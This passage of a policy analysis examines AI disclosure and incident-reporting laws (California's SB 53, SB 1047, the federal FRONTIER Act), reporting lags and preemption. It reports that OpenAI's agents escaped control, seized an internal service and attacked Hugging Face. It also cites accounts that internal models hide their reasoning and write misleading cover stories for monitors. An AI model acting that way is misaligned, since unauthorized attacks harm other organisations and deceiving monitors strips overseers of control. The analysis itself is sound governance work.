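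Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the researchers did a good job but said their report hardly addressed OpenAI's organizational failures. He said it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI's own technical report, the source of the May and June dates, partly answers that question. But the company chose what to include, and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents during training and testing.

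Neither California nor the EU requires an independent investigation after an incident. GovAI recommends one for any sufficiently serious incident or near miss, along with rules on which records developers must keep. It also recommends better ways of identifying whose agent is responsible. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack and OpenAI had evidence that its agents had escaped, but for several days neither company knew the two were connected. If OpenAI had been required to report what it found on 5 July, an official with both reports might have linked them sooner.

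### Too high a threshold, or a law with a different purpose?

At the 10 August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The principle is sensible because other laws cover the theft of a customer list from an AI company, and an office that received hundreds of such reports would struggle to find the important ones. The Legislature's findings in SB 53 also partly support the office. They describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, and the prototype behind most of the July attack had never been deployed in SB 53's sense.

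But the same findings call for prompt notice of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and an unreleased model that hacks another company seems a good example of one. Supporters understood the law that way in 2025. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explained that governments need to hear about incidents so that they can intervene before a catastrophe. Officials can hardly do that if the duty to report begins only when someone has died.

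The office's answer also treats the July event as a cybersecurity incident that happened to involve an AI company, although the company's own models escaped its control and carried out the attack. A legislature could remove the injury condition from the loss-of-control category, which would cover such events without making ordinary data breaches reportable. It would then need a severity test to exclude trivial cases, such as an agent opening a web page it shouldn't. GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also suggests trialing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

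A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom defended SB 53 by saying its drafters designed it to be updated. In July, Wiener told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that the work wasn't finished. By September, he believed that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack.

### Would SB 1047 have made a difference?

Wiener is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have made developers report "each artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a model the bill covered, according to the California Legislature's digest. The bill defined such an incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. Both descriptions fit the July intrusion, and neither requires anyone to have been injured.

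A developer could still have disputed whether the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, which the bill defined in terms of mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparably grave harm. But that argument would have been awkward for OpenAI, which called the event the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization and warned that others would copy the method deliberately.

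That report would have had little benefit. The bill gave developers 72 hours to file. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a report to the Attorney General would have been due by 23 July, two days after the company's public disclosure.

Calvin makes a broader argument for SB 1047, which he thinks would have let California start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. These effects could have mattered more than a report, but nobody can tell whether an annual audit would have found the weakness that the agents exploited, which OpenAI hadn't known about.

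The reporting duty might have helped most on 5 July, when OpenAI staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. A report due within 72 hours would have reached the Attorney General by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI might well not have sent one, because its staff fixed the service, told the software's maker about the flaw and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

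## Do the duties still work if capabilities jump?

The effect of a reporting delay of a few days or months depends on how fast models are improving. Each of the five disclosure duties works better in some futures than others.

| Duty | Plateau | Gradual progress | Sudden progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Little value, since no new model reaches its thresholds | Good: the company sets precautions before models need them | Weak if the new ability is one the framework doesn't cover |
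| Release report | Little value, since each resembles the last | Good: test results build up into a trend | Late by the whole period of internal use, or never due |
| Training-run notice | Little value | Modest: outsiders can already see the trend | Early if the jump comes from scale, no help if it comes from better methods |
| Internal-use summary | Some value: it can confirm that no stronger model exists | Good: it tracks the gap between internal and public models | Up to three months late |
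| Incident report | Some value, since wider use still causes accidents | Good if the law covers small incidents | Fast, but in California mostly after serious harm |

If capabilities plateaued, most of the documents would record very little. Incident reports would keep some of their value because companies would go on connecting the same models to more bank accounts, hospitals and computer networks. Officials could use internal-use summaries to tell a real plateau from a company that had stopped releasing its best work, which outsiders can't otherwise do. If they knew that nothing stronger existed, they could avoid imposing a strict rule that wasn't needed.

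### Building a record

If progress is gradual, release reports are most useful as a series, because officials can see how fast scores are rising and how close models are to the thresholds in the company's framework. Legislators can then base the next rule on that record. Reports of small incidents help in the same way, although California's definition excludes most of them.

A new measurement can correct a forecast quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would manage software tasks that take a human expert about 24 hours. On 20 February, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In March, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative. The correction came from a nonprofit's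 test of a public model, not from a disclosure law.

Companies can supply evidence that outside testers can't. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the length of task their models can handle in real work inside the companies. The companies' figures made the forecast less alarming, because at an 80% success rate the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Google's figure came from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the kind of document that can serve as a transparency report under SB 53.

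SB 53 doesn't tell developers which tests to run, so each company can change its tests between reports, which may make it hard to see a trend. A short list of standard tests would fix this until models score close to the maximum on all of them.

### The reporting lag

If capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a reporting lag of L months. With a doubling time of four months and a lag of three, the factor is about 1.7. The table gives the factor for several lags that current laws create, using three doubling times. METR estimated the middle doubling time, 89 days.

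| Lag | Where it arises | Doubling every 4 months | Every 89 days | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Incident reports in New York and Illinois | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 15 days | Incident reports in California | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| 3 months | Internal-use summaries | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | Release report after six months of internal use | 2.8 | 4.1 | 8 |
| 1 year | Yearly framework review | 8 | 17 | 64 |

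Suppose officials want to learn of a new capability before it has grown by another 25%. They would have 39 days if it doubles every four months, 29 days if it doubles every 89 days, and 20 days if it doubles every two months. A 15-day reporting deadline is short enough in all three cases, while a quarterly one is too long. The difference between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one hardly matters at these speeds.

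Officials also need time to respond. Suppose models must become four times as capable before they can do something dangerous, the report takes three months to arrive, and the government needs another four months to act. If capabilities double every four months, models become dangerous in eight months, and the government acts one month before that. If they double every two months, models become dangerous in four months, and the government acts three months too late.

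A steady doubling every two months would still count as gradual progress, because anyone could extrapolate it. Progress is sudden when the pace changes and outsiders don't know. Officials who expected a four-month doubling time when it had fallen to two would underestimate capabilities by a factor of 1.7 after three months and eight after a year.

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays fixed until the report arrives. If AI speeds up AI research, as METR concluded it was doing at Anthropic, the doubling time may shrink. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, four doublings fit into a year and the factor is 16 instead of 8. The quarterly figure hardly changes, so this kind of acceleration weakens the slowest duties most.

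Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the possible feedback loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Because of the recent acceleration, Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than it had seemed. The second step remains in doubt because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could still slow the whole loop later. Davidson therefore expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is only moderately more confident that a runaway acceleration would follow.

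### What the 89 days measure

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to finish it. It pays skilled professionals, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to attempt the tasks, and averages the successful times. It gives the same tasks to a model, six times each, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

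A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

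In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizons of models since 2024 double every 89 days. It had first enlarged its set of tasks, which lowered the estimates for some versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, so part of the apparent speed depends on which tasks METR includes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, and reports that a November update with much longer tasks still found exponential growth in some capabilities.

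The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The lag calculation uses only the doubling time, so this uncertainty affects it fairly little. A 10% change in the 89-day doubling time would put growth over a year between about 13 and 24 times, instead of 17. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, an untested bias that could still change the trend.

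Doubling an AI model's time horizon does not always mean the same increase in task difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly regularly with task length, so each doubling means roughly the same increase in difficulty for today's models, as far as we can tell from these tasks.

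Time horizons are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear criteria for success, and don't cover biological weapons. They also don't measure whether a model tends to deceive its developer, what systems it can reach or how well its safeguards work. A 50% success rate, the usual threshold for a time horizon, would be far too low for running a power station but may be enough for a hacker who can try again.

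The November update also tested models on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Naam's complaint that the trend overstates what AI can do in messy research, so capability there may grow by much less than a factor of two in a quarter. Breaking into a computer system is closer to METR's original tasks, because the attempt either works or it doesn't, so the table is probably a better guide for cyberattacks.

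### Models that stay inside the company

METR's regular measurements and the release report in SB 53 both cover public models. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, SB 53 lets the company wait until release to publish the report. By then, the model may have written much of the code for its successor.

That period seems to be getting longer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The article draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. It reports that many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely, and that some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The public learned how strong one of the models was when an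 Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

A duty to report at release therefore works less well when companies are cautious about releasing models. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. If they do, reports will arrive later, and if companies stop releasing their best models, the duty will produce no reports on them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good argument for a duty that starts before release.

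SB 53 partly covers internal use. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they review risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". But they don't have to tell anyone when they make that decision, and the law doesn't specify what the quarterly summaries must contain beyond the assessment of catastrophic risk.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to fill the gap. Their paper covers any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that train and run models. They include models that the public can also use, because a company may give its own copy far more autonomy and access. They sort the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and would begin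 with four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviors the company monitors for, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- broadly, how the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones, such as a large step up in hacking;
- what safeguards apply to internal use;
- what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

The question about abilities matters most if capabilities jump suddenly, because it directly covers the gap that outsiders can't see. The question about human review would show whether people still check the work that shapes the next model. Charnock and colleagues also suggest disclosing how much of the company's internal computing goes to these models, since a sharp shift could mean that AI is taking over the research.

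Publishing some of this could do harm, because a company that learned a rival had moved much of its computing to AI-run research might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing short summaries and sending the details to regulators or outside evaluators. They admit that such reports are hard to verify, but think developers have weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic for confidential reports, because only a few officials could notice a false statement.

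### What should trigger a report

A hypothetical timeline shows how much the choice of trigger matters. A company finishes training a model in early January and starts using it widely inside the company on 15 January. On 1 February, its testers find that the model is much better at hacking than any earlier model. The next quarterly summary is due on 31 March, and the company releases the model on 1 July. The table is based on the assumptions that a duty tied to measured capability would allow 15 days to report and that capability doubles every 89 days.

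| Trigger | Report due | Lag after the discovery | Growth in that time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 July | 150 days | 3.2 | Never applies to a model that stays internal |
| Calendar | 31 March | 58 days | 1.6 | The timing has nothing to do with events |
| Internal use | 15 January | None | None | Comes before anyone has found the ability |
| Measured capability | 16 February | 15 days | 1.1 | Depends on the company testing for the right thing |

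Release is the easiest trigger to enforce, since everyone can see when a product goes on sale. A calendar deadline is nearly as easy, because an official only needs to check that the summary arrived. The company also can't avoid the duty by delaying a launch or a test. In the example, the discovery came two months before the deadline. If it had come on 1 April, the wait would have been three months.

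An internal-use trigger gives the earliest notice of a particular model. Companies sometimes already mark the start of internal use. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of its Mythos Preview model before putting it to wide internal use, and emailing a regulator then would have taken little effort. But Charnock and colleagues point out that developers often retrain and modify internal systems continuously, so there may be no obvious starting date. A notice on 15 January would also not have included anything about hacking, but it would have let officials ask for the test results in February instead of waiting to hear about them.

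A trigger based on measured capability comes closest to what officials need to know, but it is the hardest kind to write. In early November, Cotra concluded from METR's evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, while the company was still saying it might cross it soon. If a legal duty had depended on that threshold, the company's lawyers could have defended either answer. A rule could avoid the argument by naming a test and a score, but tests become less reliable as models improve. The METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". From May 2026, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, so under a 24-hour trigger the company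 could not have known whether it had to report.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report whenever their internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The first trigger makes reporting fast when something changes, and the 90-day limit covers companies that decide nothing significant has happened. The paper leaves "significant change" for others to define, but cites a proposal that developers report when something invalidates the safety argument in their last report. The length of a report would depend on how much had changed, so during a plateau a company could mostly reaffirm its previous one with little work. If models were changing every week, companies might rush the reports or find reasons not to write them.

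None of the state laws has such a combined trigger. New York could probably come closest without a new statute, because its new office can consider further reporting requirements.

### Would there be any warning to give?

The case for early warning is strongest if progress is sudden. Under gradual progress, a good forecaster with public data will be roughly right, and a report from the developer improves the forecast a little. After a jump, forecasts based on the public trend are wrong, and the only people who know it may work for one company. Hospitals and software makers that would have fixed a flaw next year need to be told to fix it this week. If the developer reports the new capability when internal use begins, they can use the months before release to prepare. If reporting is required only at release, they lose those months.

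Companies have given such warnings voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed a large increase in its Mythos model's hacking ability before releasing it. So developers can detect at least some jumps in time to report them, and a mandate would require other companies to do what Anthropic has already done.

The opposing argument is that a sudden jump would surprise the developer too. Tests detect only the abilities that someone thought to look for. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. If Anthropic had looked only for full automation, it could have reported in good faith that it found nothing. Models may also hide the evidence. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning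 or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

These objections are serious for any duty to report a company's conclusions. For example, SB 53's internal-use summary covers the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk, so a company that has misread the evidence will pass on its mistake. The objections are less serious for a duty to report observations, such as an unexpected test score or an agent that has reached the internet without permission. OpenAI noticed an agent doing this in May but didn't understand what it meant. Officials might not have understood either, but they would have had the facts and could have compared them with reports from Google and Anthropic, whose models were also breaking out of tests that year.

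## What do the mandates cost?

The direct costs are staff time and legal work at the companies, plus the expense to the state. Fast, detailed reports would help most after a sudden jump in capabilities, but they also take the most work and expose the most secrets. The indirect harms are harder to estimate, and people who call disclosure low-regret tend to leave them out. For example, a weak law can make the public feel safer than it is, or be used as an excuse to forbid a stronger one.

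### What the state pays

Before the California Senate's final vote on SB 53 in September 2025, the state's Department of Justice expected the bill to cost it about $1.1 million in the first financial year and $2 million a year after that, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff, including attorneys, analysts and legal secretaries. The department said it couldn't absorb the cost without new funding. Planning the public computing cluster in the same law, which is unrelated to disclosure, would cost another $2.5 million.

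The estimate seems to predate the amendment that moved incident reports from the Department of Justice to the Office of Emergency Services, so the two agencies will divide the work differently from what it describes. The cost is small either way. According to the California Senate Budget Committee's summary, the governor's 2026–27 budget gives the emergency office 1,914 positions, so eight more would increase its staff by 0.4%.

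A team that small could log reports and sue over missing ones, but it couldn't do much technical analysis of a frontier model's hacking ability. The law is cheap partly because it equips the state to do so little. Winter and Bullock want governments to collect information partly so that officials gain expertise, which would cost more than California's estimate allows for.

No comparable official figure seems to exist for the EU's duties on general-purpose models. The Commission published its impact assessment with the first draft of the AI Act in 2021, before lawmakers added those duties during negotiations.

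### What the companies pay

Companies don't seem to have published what they spend to comply with SB 53. The nearest official estimate is for the abandoned federal rule on training runs, which would have taken each company about 333 hours a year. SB 53 requires more writing than that, because a large developer must maintain a framework, report on each release and usually send the state four summaries a year. But the companies were already doing much of this work. A coalition of supporters told the Legislature that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", and a company can submit the system card it would have published anyway.

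If compliance takes five full-time employees, or about 10,000 hours a year, at $250 an hour, a company would spend $2.5 million a year. Ten such companies and $2 million in state spending would bring the total to $27 million a year. To save that much on average, the mandates would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident, the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic under SB 53, by 2.7 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from reporting rules. For a $100 billion incident, a cut of 0.027 percentage points would be enough, so the case for the law rests mostly on very large disasters.

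Outside checks add to the cost. METR's study of Anthropic's research pace took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours, not counting Anthropic's own staff time. That is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. But few people can do this work, so the price may rise when Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028.

Safety measures cost far more than reports about them. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, tighter security for training and testing its models took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". SB 53 sets no security standard, so these costs can't all be attributed to the law. But it does require companies to keep the promises in their frameworks, so complying may be expensive for a company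 that has promised expensive safeguards.

### Reports that hold up a launch

The scarcest resource the mandates use is probably safety researchers' time. Under SB 53, a company must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a model. Companies are usually in a great hurry to launch, so if the report is the only thing delaying the many teams involved, its writers will come under heavy pressure to finish, even if its quality suffers. The company is then likely to pull safety staff away from more useful work to write a hasty risk assessment.

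A duty triggered by release misses models that stay internal. It also suggests that the danger begins when customers get the model, but by then the company may have been using it for months and a thief could already have copied it.

One remedy is to separate reporting deadlines from launches. Companies could publish every three months, or within a month after a release, so that no launch would have to wait for a report. They could also withhold sensitive details for a few months, which would give them time to decide what is safe to publish and make them less likely to reveal their next product. The quarterly report could cover any internal model that is much more capable than the public ones and has been in use for longer than a set period.

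The drawback of a fixed reporting schedule is delay. At METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days, capability grows by about 26% in a month and doubles in three. A fixed schedule also means relying on tests of an older model as evidence about a newer one. That is reasonable if progress is gradual and the company's safeguards are strong enough for the models it expects to have in six months. If progress speeds up sharply, no company could keep such a margin, and the reports would have to come more often.

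A legislature could split the duty, requiring a short factual notice at release and the full analysis a month later. It could do the same for the start of internal use, since requiring a complete risk assessment at that point would create an even worse rush.

### Trade secrets and security holes

A published account of how testers drew dangerous behavior out of a model could help someone else do the same, and a description of gaps in a monitoring system would help an attacker. Competitors could also learn training methods from the reports. SB 53 lets companies redact their reports, but only as much as necessary on a few grounds, such as protecting trade secrets and security, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

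Redaction protects the company but leaves readers with less information, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment did. It is also hard to police, because the company decides what is necessary and no agency routinely compares the published text with the original. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would also let companies redact "risk-prevention mechanisms", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Read broadly, that phrase could cover most of what outsiders want to know about safeguards.

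Confidential reports aren't published, but the state has to keep them secret. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California's agencies must take care with trade secrets and security when they share incident reports. A report could still leak from any recipient, and a file on how several companies' agents had escaped would be valuable to a hacker. California limits the damage a leak could do by requiring only a short, plain description of each incident, but this also gives officials less information.

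### Should companies share all their research?

Some people think AI companies keep far too much secret. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has proposed "total research transparency" as part of a deal in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. Roughly, researchers everywhere could see anything a company's own researchers can see, including training code and experimental results, and could run the same experiments themselves. Model weights and customer data would stay secure.

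The argument for open research starts from how outside evaluation works now. Evaluators have to know in advance what to ask for and justify each fact they want to publish by showing how it bears on risk. Companies' lawyers check the answers, and for months a handful of evaluators may be the only outsiders who can discuss the evidence. If the research were open, outsiders could look around without a list of questions and find problems nobody had thought of. Researchers at rival companies, who know the most and have a motive to find fault, could object to a dangerous practice as soon as they saw it. A company would also find it harder to train a model that was secretly loyal to it and then sell that model to governments.

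Without an international deal, full openness would make companies lose the intellectual property on which much of their value rests, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. A method that doubled the speed of research would reach everyone at once, though this would do much less harm under a deal that limited how fast anyone could develop AI. Full openness would therefore be a high-regret policy for a government that adopted it alone if other countries never cooperated. Giving a few outside evaluators the same access as employees, as Anthropic has promised METR, captures some of the benefit with much smaller losses.

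### Can the government make companies say this?

The First Amendment restricts the American government's power to make people or companies speak. But courts have long allowed governments to require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, such a rule is generally valid if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial and the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. A rule that makes a company express an opinion usually faces a much stricter test.

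In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California found parts of two state laws probably unconstitutional on this ground. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the requirement forced them to take positions on contested political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a rule that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and give the assessments to the state on request.

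There are good reasons to expect SB 53 to survive a challenge. The court's main worry about the second law was that businesses would have to judge the harmfulness of other people's speech and, in effect, censor it for the state. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk instead concern what a company's own product can do, such as whether a model can break into a hospital network. Companies also choose their own thresholds and wording, so the state has less influence over what they say. But like the second law, SB 53 requires companies to give an opinion about how dangerous their own products are, and a judge who saw the summaries as compelled opinion could still apply the stricter test.

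Legislatures can reduce the legal risk by asking for facts instead of conclusions. For example, they can ask for test scores, the date internal use began and the number of times agents left a test environment.

### False assurance

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. His objection also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because it too covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

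The attack on Hugging Face is an example of false assurance. In 2025, supporters promoted the bill as a way for the state to learn when companies lost control of their models. Anyone who relied on that description would have expected OpenAI to be required to report the attack to California, but it was not. Published test results can also give false assurance. The governor's expert group cautioned, in a passage that supporters quoted to the Legislature, that readers may take a company's evaluations as a guarantee of safety.

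Without a law, people would still be reassured by voluntary system cards, and no statute would penalize a misleading one. SB 53 doesn't certify that any model is safe, whereas a license would carry the government's approval and could mislead people more if the official tests were poor. The more likely danger with disclosure is that legislators become complacent. The emergency office could reduce that risk by listing, in its yearly report, known incidents that fell outside the law's definitions.

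### An advantage for the biggest companies

Paperwork costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. In the earlier example, the $2.5 million bill would be 0.5% of revenue for a company just over California's $500 million threshold and 0.005% for a company with $50 billion. A start-up below the threshold doesn't have to write a framework, summarize its risk assessments or send the state reports on internal use. The final law still gives smaller companies some light duties, though supporters told the Legislature that SB 53 would place "no burden on smaller companies".

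Other transparency laws do less to spare small developers. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) points out that California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data.

Revenue is a crude measure, however. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold very little would escape SB 53's main duties, no matter how capable its model was. The FRONTIER Act's main duties would apply to a frontier developer that had more than $50 million in revenue and had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

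Suspicion of the large companies grew in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might not be able to absorb the costs as easily as OpenAI.

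Kimura's point is much stronger against mandatory safeguards than against disclosure, because safeguards cost much more. The lobbying over SB 53 also doesn't fit the idea that big companies wanted the bill as a barrier to competition. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it, according to the California Senate Rules Committee.

### Several sets of rules

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who supports the act, presents it as an alternative to fifty different state regimes. So far only three states have frontier safety laws of this kind, and New York copied most of California's text. CSIS found that the same four measures recur in state and foreign rules, and that the states had mostly enacted modest bills that follow what companies already do.

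The duplication still costs something. After an incident, a company's lawyers may have to check it against the definitions of three states and the EU and then file with several agencies, with deadlines as short as 24 hours if lives are in danger. But a company that meets New York's deadline will usually meet California's as well, and it can reuse most of the text. The objection will become more serious if the states' rules diverge, and California is already considering stricter ones.

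### Federal preemption

Preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, would end the duplication, but it could also prevent states from requiring more than a light federal disclosure standard. The low-regret argument assumes that lawmakers can tighten the rules if the reports alarm them. If federal law barred states from doing that, the argument would depend on Congress acting in time.

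Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's June blueprint for a national standard as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The national rule would then start from compromises the states had already made with the industry.

So far, the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the attempts:

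- In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state AI laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict.

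Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and his group says the commission has no such authority either. Democratic senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz have proposed repealing the December order, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Murphy's office.

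Pressure may work even if Butler is right about the law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker, notice-based law. Colorado may have had other reasons, since the act had been controversial from the start.

A statute would settle the matter, but Obernolte and Trahan's June draft drew criticism even from people who want federal rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who helped write the fullest defense of disclosure as a low-regret policy, thought the draft was the best federal proposal yet but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

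The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption, according to Capitol Releases. The resulting FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, but California's SB 53 has been in force since January, so a court might not regard its obligations as new. The bill is stronger in several ways than the law it would displace. The terms below come from Trahan's office and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

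| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | Required topics, no minimum standard | Minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would set |
| Loss of control over a model | Reportable only after death or injury | Reportable without any injury |
| Outside checks | None | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers |
| Power to stop a model | None | Temporary emergency orders |
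| Main penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack under the federal definition. States would therefore lose less at first than the word "preemption" suggests, and their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the act. States would lose more later if the federal rules fell behind the technology. The bill would let officials raise the size thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if a better algorithm made smaller training runs dangerous.

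*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, also points out that the FRONTIER Act leaves out the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft, so an employee could lose their job for tipping off the government. The commentary warns that the federal law might not survive judicial review. If a court struck down its duties but left the preemption clause standing, companies would be bound by neither the federal duties nor the preempted state rules.

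As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no preemption statute. The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

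A federal floor would meet most of the objection, but someone would have to decide which law protects people better. A state might set a stricter reporting deadline, such as 72 hours, but cover fewer incidents than the federal act. If judges compared the two laws clause by clause, companies would have to follow the state's deadline and the federal definition of an incident. If they compared the laws as a whole, one would displace the other. Comparing clause by clause would preserve more protection, but it would also leave more differences between state laws.

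## Has mandatory disclosure changed behaviour in other fields?

Governments have relied on disclosure since at least 1906, when the United States passed the Pure Food and Drug Act, and researchers have since measured what some of these rules achieved. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes the chain of events a disclosure rule has to set off, called the action cycle. People must see the information, understand it and take it into account when they choose a product or service. The company must then notice that their choices have changed and reduce the risk in response.

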